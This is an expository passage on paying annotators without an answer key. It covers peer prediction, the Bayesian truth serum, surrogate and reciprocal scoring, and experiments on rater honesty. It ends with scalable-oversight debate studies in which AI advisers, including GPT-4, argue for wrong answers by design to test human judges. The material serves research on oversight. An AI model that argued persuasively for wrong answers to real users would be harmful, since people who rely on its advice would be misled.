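Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the advantage of blind agreement by comparing raters on several items. In the simplest version, Ana and Ben both label item 1, only Ana labels item 2, and only Ben labels item 3. Ana earns one point if she and Ben agree on item 1, and loses one if her label for item 2 matches his for item 3. Items 2 and 3 are unrelated, so a match between their labels reflects only how often the two raters would agree by accident.

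If Ana and the other annotator are each right 80 percent of the time and half of the answers they judge are correct, their judgments of the same item match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their judgments of two different items match half of the time. Ana's average pay is the difference between these rates, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points. (A shortened formula in the paper drops a factor of two and would give 0.09.) If both always say "correct", their judgments always match, and they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If either flips a coin, the two match rates are equal, so the average pay is also zero.

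The payment can be negative on a single item, so the requester adds one point to every payment and scales the total to cover the effort of reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone reads carefully and reports honestly, nobody gains by deviating, and no other equilibrium pays more. Unlike the original peer-prediction method, theirs works without the requester knowing how accurate the raters are.

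The incentive weakens when one label dominates. If 95 percent of the answers are sound, two raters who are each right 80 percent of the time earn only 0.03 points, because they would agree on most items anyway. A requester looking for rare errors would have to raise the payments about fivefold or add more faulty answers to the batch.

A rater also needs competent peers to score well. Ana earns 0.06 points when Ben is right only 60 percent of the time, although her own work hasn't changed.

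Over a whole batch, each of Ana's labels counts once in a same-item comparison and once in a different-item comparison. A label therefore earns points when it is more common on its own item than on other items, even if most raters disagree with it. If other raters say "incorrect" about 10 percent of items overall but 30 percent say it about the warfarin answer, "incorrect" earns 0.20 points there. If those percentages are reversed because nearly everyone misses this error, an honest "incorrect" loses 0.20 points, so the rule cannot reward knowledge that nobody else has.

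### What "unsure" earns

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proofs cover two labels. To see what happens if a requester simply adds "unsure" as a third, suppose that Ben knows the truth about 60 percent of the items, half of them sound, and honestly says "unsure" about the rest. Ana is looking at an item that she finds doubtful. Her pay depends on whether Ben doubts the same items as she does or different ones:

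| What Ana reports | Ben's doubts unrelated to the item | Ben unsure about this item too |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | 0 | 0.60 |
| A coin-flip guess | 0 | −0.30 |
| The right answer, which she has looked up | 0.30 | −0.30 |

When Ana's doubt is private, perhaps because she never learned about blood thinners, she can't use it to predict whether Ben is unsure. "Unsure" matches his label 40 percent of the time, on this item as on any other, so it earns zero. A guess earns zero for the same reason, so honesty neither raises nor lowers Ana's pay.

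Annotators who lean even slightly toward one answer earn more by giving it than by answering "unsure". If an annotator is 60 percent sure, and is scored against a peer who always gives a verdict and is right 80 percent of the time, giving that answer earns 0.06 points on average. The requester could restore a 70 percent confidence threshold on balanced items by paying 0.12 points for every "unsure". But an annotator could then mark the whole batch "unsure" without reading it and earn two thirds as much as someone who read every item and was right 80 percent of the time.

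When both raters doubt the same items, honesty is strictly better, because "unsure" becomes a recognisable feature of those items. Such shared doubt seems quite realistic for questions that leave out the dosage or the names of the patient's tablets. But the last row of the table shows a serious side effect. If Ana looks up a hard item and expects Ben to be unsure about it, she earns more by hiding the answer she has found. The payments would therefore discourage raters from resolving hard items, even if the requester wanted answers to them.

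With more than two labels, the requester must also decide which ones count as agreeing. Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016) propose a scheme called correlated agreement in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. The requester counts two labels as a match if raters give that pair more often on the same item than on different items, even if the labels differ. No equilibrium pays more than the honest one, and honesty always pays more than strategies that ignore the items. Given enough items, the requester can learn which labels match from the reports themselves.

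This can count doubt as agreement with a verdict. Suppose raters label sound answers "correct" 80 percent of the time, "unsure" 15 percent and "incorrect" 5 percent, and faulty answers 30, 30 and 40 percent. The first rater says "unsure" and the second says "incorrect" on 6.4 percent of shared items, compared with 5.1 percent by chance, because both labels are more common on faulty answers. The scheme therefore treats the two labels as a match.

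According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), correlated agreement makes honesty strictly best if no two labels have the same pattern of positive and negative relations with the other rater's labels. Here "unsure" and "incorrect" have the same pattern, so raters earn the same for either. This happens whenever similar raters' labels are connected only by whether the answer is right or wrong, because "unsure" must then lean towards one verdict or be unrelated to both. To distinguish "unsure" from the other labels, the batch needs a third kind of item that raters tend to recognise, such as ambiguous questions. One benefit of treating "unsure" and "incorrect" alike is that a rater who finds an error gets credit when a less knowledgeable peer is only unsure.

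*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) offers a scheme that handles private doubt better. Raters earn nothing unless their labels match. A match pays one point divided by the square root of the share of items on which two raters both give that label, so labels that raters often agree on pay less.

Suppose each rater is unsure about a random fifth of a balanced batch and right about 80 percent of the rest. Two raters both say "unsure" on 4 percent of items, so matching on "unsure" pays 1/√0.04, or 5 points. They both say "correct" on about 22 percent, so matching on "correct" pays about 2.1. A rater with no idea of the answer has a 20 percent chance of matching with "unsure", which earns 1 point on average, and a 40 percent chance with "correct", which earns 0.86. In this example, anyone less than about 64 percent sure of a verdict does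 better to say "unsure", even though the requester set no threshold.

If everyone always gives the same label, they earn 1 point, compared with 1.13 if everyone is honest. That small difference may not make up for the effort of reading. Payments for reporting doubt are also rare and large, which cautious raters may dislike.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, raters answer each item and predict what percentage of other raters will give each possible answer. Raters score well when their answer is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its average predicted share. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

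Suppose 30 percent of raters say the warfarin answer is incorrect, and the average prediction was 20 percent. Those raters score ln(30/20), or 0.41. The other 70 percent score ln(70/80), or −0.13, because the average prediction for their answer was 80 percent. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

Raters can expect a higher score for answering honestly because holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it. In the example from Miller and colleagues, raters who found an error expect 46 percent of others to find one, while raters who found none expect 29 percent. The average prediction falls between these figures, so a rater who found an error expects "error" to be reported more often than the average prediction. In a large crowd, that rater expects a score of about 0.15 for reporting the error and −0.19 for hiding it.

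Private doubt scores better here than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If a fifth of the raters are unsure at random, and everyone predicts this correctly, "unsure" scores zero. A guess of "no error" scores −0.04 on average and a guess of "error" −0.18, because the logarithm lowers the score for a surprisingly rare answer more than it raises the score for a surprisingly common one. "Unsure" can score very well when raters underestimate how many will choose it. If they predict 10 percent and 25 percent choose it, it scores 0.92.

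The serum also lets the warfarin rater predict that most people will miss the error. But this doesn't fully protect a rater whom few others agree with. If only 2 percent of raters notice the error and the rest assume that about 10 percent will call any given answer wrong, "incorrect" scores −1.61.

Few annotation projects could afford the original version, which needs a large crowd for every item and an extra answer from each rater. Lehmann notes that later versions work with two or three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in one of these, raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

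### Scoring a stated probability against another rater's label

A requester without an answer key might apply the quadratic rule to raters' stated probabilities, treating another rater's label as the truth. This makes honest raters look too confident. Suppose a rater is 90 percent sure that an answer is incorrect, and peers are right 80 percent of the time. The chance that a peer says "incorrect" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, so the rater earns the most by stating 74. A rater who is certain would state 80. The requester could convert a 74 back to 90, but this would exaggerate the confidence of raters who honestly reported 74.

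Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the payment instead of the reports. If peers are wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions, the requester pays

(0.8 × score if the peer is right − 0.2 × score if the peer is wrong)/0.6.

A rater who states 90 percent "incorrect" would score 0.99 under the quadratic rule if the answer is incorrect and 0.19 if it is correct. With 20 cents at stake, the rater earns 25.1 cents when the peer says "incorrect" and loses 1.5 cents when the peer says "correct". If the answer is incorrect, the peer says so 80 percent of the time, so the rater earns 19.8 cents on average, the same as with an answer key. The average also matches the answer-key payment if the answer is correct, so stating 90 percent is again the rater's best choice.

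This scheme doesn't need a separate "unsure" button. If 30 percent of the answers are faulty, an annotator who knows nothing about an item can state a 30 percent chance that its answer is faulty, and stating any other number would earn less on average.

The correction makes pay more variable. The two possible payments for a 90 percent report differ by 16 cents with an answer key, 27 cents when peers are right 80 percent of the time, and 80 cents when they are right only 60 percent of the time. The requester must also add a fixed amount to keep payments from falling below zero.

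To estimate error rates without an answer key, Liu and Chen give each item to three raters and count how often they agree. Suppose that each rater calls 38 percent of answers incorrect, each pair agrees on "incorrect" for 22 percent, and all three agree on it for 15.9 percent. If they guessed independently, a pair would agree on "incorrect" only 14 percent of the time and all three 5 percent. The extra agreement must come from the answers, and solving three equations shows that 30 percent of the answers are faulty and that raters err 20 percent of the time.

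The same figures would also appear if 70 percent of the answers were faulty and every rater reported the opposite of what they saw. The requester therefore needs to know from another source whether most answers are sound. If every rater always says "incorrect", the requester can tell from the equations that the labels carry no information, and pays nothing.

Once the estimates are good enough, honesty is each rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do, as long as the others' labels carry some information and each rater uses one strategy for all their items. This is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using the method to score forecasts about research replications, including questions that would never be resolved.

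The main weakness is again the error that almost everyone misses, because Liu and Chen assume that each rater's error rates are the same on every item. Suppose that raters miss 20 percent of errors on average but 90 percent of errors like the warfarin one. A rater who knows this, and is certain that such an answer is incorrect, expects a peer to say "incorrect" only 10 percent of the time. Under the error rates used in the correction, peers would say it 20 percent of the time even about a sound answer. The rater would therefore earn the most by stating a 0 percent chance that the answer is incorrect. Scoring hard items separately, with their own error rates, would help if the requester could identify them.

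*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) contrasts surrogate scoring with proxy scoring, which applies a proper scoring rule directly to a stand-in for the truth, such as the average of other people's forecasts. Proxy scoring is simple to explain, and it rewards honest reports if raters think the average is a better guide to the truth than their own opinion. But a specialist who thinks the average will be wrong has a reason to move their report towards it.

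In reciprocal scoring, proposed by Karger and colleagues in 2021, everyone states a probability, and the members of a group earn more the closer their median is to the median of a separate group. A median is often more accurate than the typical individual, and Lehmann argues that collusion is harder in groups than in pairs. The method should also reward shared doubt, because two groups facing an ambiguous item would probably both end up near the middle. But Lehmann doubts that experts would reveal private information that the other group's median is unlikely to reflect. One rater who knows about warfarin can barely move their own group's median and has no reason to expect the other group's to move at all.

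A requester could draw the reference group from people who know more than the raters, such as pharmacists. The raters would then have good reason to expect that group's answers to be close to the truth. The pharmacists would still need their own reason to be careful.

### What raters have to believe about each other

The Nash-equilibrium proofs show that a rater earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. Requesters can't guarantee that everyone else will be, so Lehmann calls it potentially deceptive to tell raters that they will earn the most by being truthful.

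The original peer-prediction method and the truth serum also assume a common prior: everyone starts with the same beliefs about the items and draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. Lehmann points out that published datasets show people starting from quite different beliefs. For example, a pharmacist and a student would bring different beliefs to the same chatbot answer. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for beliefs in advance, which would reduce the problem but add work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs much less agreement about beliefs, but each rater has to label several similar items, and the more ambitious schemes need enough items to estimate how labels relate.

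Raters can also collude. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know whom they will be compared with, which prevents private deals between two people but doesn't stop a whole crowd from settling on an easy convention. Their rule no longer rewards giving every item the same label, but it would reward calling long replies "correct" and short ones "incorrect". If half of the replies are long, two raters who do this agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.50 points each. Honest raters who are right 80 percent of the time earn 0.18.

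The proof that no equilibrium pays more than honesty doesn't cover raters who label by reply length, because Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. Real raters can see a reply's length at a glance. A requester could check whether labels follow length, or choose pairs of replies of similar length, but would have to guess which shortcut the raters are using.

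Adding some trustworthy reports helps against blind conventions. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. Other raters don't need to know who the trusted rater is. Suppose everyone else always says "correct" and 5 percent of comparisons are with a trusted rater who is right 80 percent of the time. Reading and reporting honestly then earns 0.009 points per item instead of zero. That is enough for the proof, but the requester would have to raise payments twentyfold to give the first honest rater the usual 0.18.

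### Bonuses with a cut-off

All these guarantees concern average scores, but platforms often pay a bonus only above a cut-off or dismiss people who fall below one. A rater then cares about the chance of passing the cut-off, and a lie that lowers the average score can raise that chance. Zhang and colleagues show this for correlated agreement with two items. An honest rater can get the worst possible score, which happens 5 percent of the time if both raters are right 80 percent of the time and the items are balanced. A rater who always gives the same label can't get that score, so a rater might prefer this strategy if the worst score meant suspension.

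The peer truth serum creates the opposite temptation because it pays more for agreeing on rarer labels. If "incorrect" is the rarest label, a rater who needs at least one top payment can improve their chances by labeling every item "incorrect".

Zhang and colleagues look for schemes under which honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach any given score, as long as the other rater is honest. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever the cut-off and however much they dislike risk.

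The requester can turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized rule does. But holding one draw for a whole batch discards most of what the requester learned about the rater. For output agreement on 100 items, a single draw makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Splitting the batch into separate groups and holding a draw for each recovers part of that sensitivity.

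The other solution, enforced agreement, works for tasks with two labels. The requester decides in advance how many of each to allow, for instance 50 "correct" and 50 "incorrect". If a rater says "correct" 70 times, a program flips 20 of those labels at random, then pays the rater for agreement with another rater. Overusing the popular label no longer helps, because the program removes the excess. A rater who wants the best labels to remain after the flips should report what they saw. The flips affect only the payment calculation, so the requester can keep the original labels.

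In simulations based on real annotation data with two labels, enforced agreement responded more strongly to effort than the other dominance-based schemes unless the two labels were almost equally common. When the goal was high effort from raters, enforced agreement with a cut-off bonus also cost less than the best linear payment.

Enforced agreement loses its dominance guarantee when there are more than two labels, so a requester can't just add "unsure" as a third. For tasks with three or more labels, Zhang and colleagues found that the peer truth serum with separate draws was the most sensitive scheme that kept the guarantee. The scheme requires that a peer be more likely to give a label when the rater holds that opinion than when the rater holds any other. An "unsure" label meets this condition when raters share the doubt, but not when the doubt is private, because then an unsure rater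 has no more reason than anyone else to expect a peer to be unsure.

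## Do peer-based payments work on real people?

The proofs behind peer prediction show that honesty pays if everyone else is honest, but not that people will choose to be honest. Most participants in the first controlled experiment on such a scheme chose not to be honest.

### Players who learned to agree

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers play a game about Halloween. A group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. One house gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gives out M&M's 70 percent of the time. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player by comparing the players' claims. The sweet represents a rater's impression of an item, and the clown represents the requester, who can't check that impression.

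In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds together. Each round paid as follows, and players received their average over all the rounds plus $1 for taking part:

| Player's claim | Another player claims M&M's | Another player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects to earn 92 cents by reporting them truthfully and 67 cents by lying, while a player with gummy bears expects 90 cents for the truth and 57 cents for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but if all three always claim M&M's, each earns the full $1.50. Many groups worked this out, and the share of games in which everyone was claiming M&M's regardless of their sweet rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent. Only about 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Players earned an average of $1.13 per round,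 compared with 91 cents if all had been honest, so a requester would have paid about 24 percent more for worse information.

Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents per round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15 percent in the first version.

The game favoured fixed pay, so peer prediction may not be as bad as this result makes it look. Players only had to report a sweet they could see, so honesty took no effort, whereas an annotator has to read the item first. Gao and colleagues accept this, and suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than gaming the payments.

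The game also made coordination easy. Players kept the same partners and saw a summary of their claims after every round, whereas an annotation platform can compare a rater with a different stranger on each item. The instructions said that false claims were acceptable. Because the people on fixed pay never saw anyone else's claims, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the dishonesty may partly come from the scheme having several equilibria. Gao and colleagues had tried to fix this with two four-player versions. In one, it no longer made sense for everybody to give the same answer. In the other, giving the same answer paid only 15 cents each, while honesty paid an average of 50 cents. Few groups settled on a blind convention in either version, but no group settled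 on honesty.

These results are weak evidence that people reject honesty even when it pays, because the benefit was either small or hard to work out. In the 15-cent version, a player with gummy bears and three honest partners could expect 39 cents for telling the truth and 37 for lying, a difference hardly anybody would notice. In the other version, honesty was worth about 17 cents per round, but the payment table was confusing. Someone claiming M&M's earned $1.50 if exactly two of the others did too, 80 cents if all three did, and 10 cents if only one did. More than half of the players in that version used a strategy close to random.

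### Admitting that a name is unfamiliar

The Bayesian truth serum has done better. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brands, scientific terms and famous names they recognised. One third of the items were invented. Saying an item is unfamiliar is fairly close to pressing "I'm not sure", and claiming to know an invented one is overclaiming.

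As the truth serum requires, people also predicted how many others would recognise each item. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the third with the highest scores won $25 each. In the comparison groups, a random third won. The second experiment, with 117 students, paid for each answer according to its score and showed the payment immediately. Some groups in each experiment also earned a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise, 10 cents in the first and 25 in the second. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to know:

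| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither truth serum nor bonus | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. Without the bonus, claims to know real items fell only from 58 to 57 percent in the first experiment and from 58 to 54 percent in the second, so people hadn't just started saying no to everything. They also spent about a minute longer on the first questionnaire when the truth serum determined their pay.

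Even under the truth serum, 54 percent of people in the second experiment still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction". They probably confused it with "interjection", and paying for honesty can't remove a sincere mistake.

Another experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, and paid both groups 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. People who had signed the oath claimed to know 52 percent of the invented items, while people under the truth serum claimed to know 21 percent.

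In all of these experiments, Weaver and Prelec told the truth-serum groups that honest people score higher. They added that an MIT professor had invented the method and that the journal *Science* had published it. People may have been responding to these assurances rather than to the payments.

In a third experiment, with 27 people, Weaver and Prelec left out the assurance and didn't ask for honesty. They told participants only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants, and showed them the payment after each item. These participants claimed to know 19 percent of the invented items, compared with 24 percent for the flat-pay group in the second experiment and 13 percent for the group with the truth serum and the assurance. But they improved over time, and on the last 15 items they made the fewest false claims of the three groups, although their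 lead over the group with the assurance was not statistically significant.

People can apparently learn from the payments alone. This is the cleanest evidence for the truth serum in Weaver and Prelec's work, but it comes from a small group that had no bonus for exaggerating, and the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment. The payments were also based on the final scores of people who had received the assurance, so participants were in effect learning from a fixed answer key and couldn't change each other's pay by agreeing on a convention, as the Halloween players did.

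### Testing a promise instead of a payment

Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for telling people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how. Most trials of the truth serum use this method, and they can't show that the scoring works, because researchers could make the same promise and then pay at random.

An experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017), which Lehmann describes, comes close to separating the two. People flipped coins and rolled dice, then reported their own results, earning more for heads and high numbers. The promise reduced their exaggeration. Showing another group their truth-serum scores after each report added little, so most of the benefit came from the promise.

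The same problem affects *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), whose task was much closer to annotation. The researchers hired online workers to analyse content and compared social and financial incentives. Accuracy rose when workers had to think in advance about their peers' responses and money depended on it. The other incentives generally had weak effects. One financial scheme used a description of the truth serum and, according to Lehmann, produced significantly more accurate answers than a proper scoring rule.

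That result could have come from the promise, or from workers considering how someone else would read the same material. If it was the latter, a requester could get some of the benefit by asking raters what they think others will say. Shaw and colleagues also found that accuracy varied considerably with task difficulty and that workers in India did worse than US workers under every scheme. Choosing suitable raters may therefore matter as much as choosing the payment.

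Lehmann concludes that the intimidation method robustly improves accuracy, which is a little generous given some results in the same review. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the method made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and language knowledge. It helped slightly when the questionnaire had a preselected answer, because people were less likely to leave that answer in place. Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating to a public good. About 40 percent voted yes when the donation was real and 81 percent when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and it worked only on women and inexperienced participants.

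Few trials have explained the payments instead. In one by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one. They could draw a marble from the right box as a clue, but only by doing an extra unpaid task. One group earned money by betting on other people's answers. The researchers explained the betting rules in full, without hinting that honesty was best. This group did more of the extra tasks than people who were simply asked for an answer, but fewer than people who bet on the actual box. Doing the tasks made answers more accurate.

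This partly answers the worry raised by the Halloween game. When information takes work to get, paying people by comparison with their peers can work better than paying them a flat amount. However, in a second study, the betting scheme made people feel they understood the task less well, and in another experiment a closely related scheme had no effect on honesty. Lehmann also describes two trials of the peer truth serum, one with students grading each other's work and one with clickworkers reporting on themselves. In both, the researchers explained the scheme's basic features to participants and found small but significant improvements in data quality.

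### Whether the promise is true

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the promise was true for the people who received it, partly because they believed it. When they were also offered the bonus for claiming recognition, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.93 on average and denying it scored 0.27. The researchers also calculated scores for people who were offered the bonus without the promise. In that group, claiming to know an invented item would have scored 0.23 and denying it 0.08, because people exaggerated more than their peers predicted.

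A requester can check only afterwards whether the promise was true, and it may turn out to be false. In a study of energy prices by Zhou and colleagues (2019), experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25 percent got a high score, and so did those who predicted a rise of more than 50 percent. Experts who predicted anything in between got a negative score, so those who honestly held that view would have scored higher by lying.

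Many trials also pay a bonus only to the top third of scorers, as Weaver and Prelec did in their first experiment. This turns the scheme into a contest, which is even further from the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

A misleading promise might cost someone answering a single survey a few cents, but it matters more to annotators who live on this work. The rater who knows about warfarin when most others don't could lose money on every such item by trusting the requester, and would have no way of finding out why. Lehmann warns that people who discover the promise isn't fully correct may stop trusting instructions, which would hurt honest requesters too.

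When Danz and colleagues told people that honesty paid best under a proper scoring rule, the claim didn't depend on what anyone else did. With peer-based pay, it would be fairer to tell raters that their bonus depends on how their answers compare with other people's, that honesty should pay best on average if most others are honest too, and that someone with unusual knowledge may lose out. That is less persuasive than a promise from MIT, and nobody knows how well it would work.

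### Predicting people who know more

Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain, because it pays people for predicting another group's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). According to Lehmann, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group simply gave their forecasts, another earned money under a proper scoring rule based on what happened, and the third earned it under reciprocal scoring.

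The people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under the proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than the people who were simply asked. The reciprocal-scoring group also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-scoring group. This is the strongest evidence for paying without an answer key, because the task took real effort and the researchers could check the answers.

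But the participants were predicting "superforecasters" rather than their peers. These were people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, whom the researchers had recruited separately. The best way to predict that group was to look for the truth, so the experiment supports scoring raters against a panel of pharmacists, for example, but provides little evidence about scoring raters against each other.

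Karger and colleagues also ran a study in which two teams of expert forecasters did predict each other's answers. They estimated how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the teams' median answers were fairly similar. Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened under other policies. The payment rewarded agreement, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

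Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find, to stop forecasters from holding back private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. With three other raters, as in a typical annotation project, the chance that they all miss it is 73 percent. Annotators also usually work alone, so they couldn't share the fact if they found it.

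Proxy scoring against other people's combined forecasts also has some support. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tested it on low-probability events. Its forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from simply asking people, and about as accurate as those from the Brier score. This could help a requester looking for rare but dangerous medical advice, who might otherwise need a very large set of checked answers to score small probabilities directly. In *Swissnoise*, a test on an online polling platform, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, in which people trade bets on an outcome. However, they did not compare it with the cheaper option of just asking.

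### What would make these schemes usable

Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend these schemes for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Lehmann mainly blames their complexity, since a payment can't change the behaviour of people who don't understand how their answers affect it. This explanation seems right for annotation too. Scoring raters against trusted experts looks the most promising, but a requester who has those experts could often use their answers to create gold questions instead.

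Simpler schemes and larger randomised trials could change the verdict. Lehmann argues that the schemes should be compared with simply asking people, which is the current practice when answers can't be checked. Participants also need to know something about the subject. In several of the studies Lehmann reviews, they did little better than random guessing, which leaves almost nothing for a payment to improve. Researchers should pay people as the scheme prescribes, without adding a prize for the top third, and test whether different correct explanations of the same scheme lead to different behaviour. They could also let groups communicate to see how easily people collude.

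None of the experiments above tested payment for an "unsure" label, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether peer-based pay would make raters use that label honestly. A useful trial would have raters judge chatbot answers that pharmacists had already checked, with "unsure" as an option. One group would get flat pay and a request to be honest. A second would get peer-based pay with a plain explanation, and a third would get the same pay and explanation plus a carefully worded statement about when honesty pays. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the statement. The trial should run for weeks with changing partners, because the Halloween players learned to game the payments within 20 rounds.

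## How have human judges of AI answers been paid for their confidence?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers who study it give human judges questions they can't settle alone, let them hear from advisers who may be arguing for the wrong side, and ask how sure they are of their verdict. The researchers usually know the correct answers, so they could use a scoring rule to pay judges for calibration on every question, but the best-known experiments paid by the hour.

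Most of this work tests debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where the judge hears from one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A rater who reads a single persuasive chatbot answer about warfarin is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

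### Points on a leaderboard

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, came closest to paying for calibration. Their judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, while the advisers had read the stories and could quote short passages. The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student.

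The researchers scored each judge with the logarithmic rule, taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer and subtracting 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue the session. Before the deduction, a judge who was certain of the right answer scored 0, and one who gave it 50 percent scored −1. A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score, and the researchers asked them to maximize it, but every judge earned the same hourly wage regardless of score.

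The deduction for each extra round was included because debaters with unlimited time could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then no longer depend on them. It makes judges weigh each extra round against what they expect to learn. A judge who is 80 percent sure expects a score of −0.72, so another round is worth the 0.05 deduction only if the judge expects to be more than about 82 percent sure afterward.

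The table shows the results for human and AI advisers. The AI was GPT-4, a leading model at the time. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped the final probabilities into 10-point bands and averaged the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Advisers | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 | −0.89 |
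| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 | −1.16 |

In three of the four conditions, the average judge would have scored better by stating 50 percent at the start and stopping. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the length penalty, but the penalty can't fully explain it. With the 0.05 per round added back, the three averages are −1.04, −1.01 and −0.95, about the same as for a constant 50 percent. These judges picked the right answer at least 74 percent of the time, and a judge who was right 74 percent of the time and always stated 74 percent would average −0.83. A few confident mistakes probably lowered the averages, since giving 95 percent to the wrong answer scores −4.3 and giving it 99 percent scores −6.6.

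The judges' overconfidence was concentrated above 90 percent, where it appeared in all four conditions. Below that, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Judges who ended a human debate at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time. At that accuracy, stating 95 percent instead of 88 lowers the expected score by about 0.05, the same as the penalty for one extra round, while stating 99 percent lowers it by 0.28. The scoring rule therefore penalized near-certainty but did not eliminate overconfidence.

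It is impossible to tell whether the scores helped, because no group of judges worked without them. The judges also learned the right answer after every session, which may have improved their calibration by itself. Two features of the scoring could have discouraged honesty. The screen showed judges what they would score under either outcome, and a similar display made students less honest in the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues. The leaderboard also gave judges who cared about finishing first a reason to gamble.

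The length penalty may also have led judges to stop too early. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, judges stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, they stopped immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in these cases, or rewarding correctness more strongly.

### Flat pay and useful doubt

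Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same set of stories, with language models as the advisers. They hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them all $35 an hour throughout. After a week of training and a week of test questions, they kept 21, based on how often the annotators agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the right answers.

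The 21 judges made 953 judgments. They were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Judges were also better calibrated after debates, as measured by the Brier score, and they tended to be underconfident.

Judges gave probabilities in steps of 5 percentage points and couldn't go above 95%, so anyone who was certain had to understate their confidence. They also couldn't answer 50%, so a judge with no idea had to lean one way or the other. That made it a forced choice, even though judges answered with a probability.

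The judges' stated confidence was useful despite the flat pay. For debates that judges read without taking part, Khan and colleagues discarded every judgment below 75 percent confidence. This kept 65 percent of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94 percent. If accuracy on the full set was 88 percent, the discarded judgments were right about 77 percent of the time, although the judges had stated confidence of between 55 and 70 percent in them.

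These figures show how over-abstention could realistically happen. If the researchers had paid 20 cents for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 15 cents for "unsure", answering would have paid better only for judges who were more than 75 percent confident. Judges who trusted their own stated confidence would have abstained on about a third of the questions, earning 15 cents for each instead of the 15.4 cents they would have earned on average by answering. The researchers would have lost a third of their labels, most of them right.

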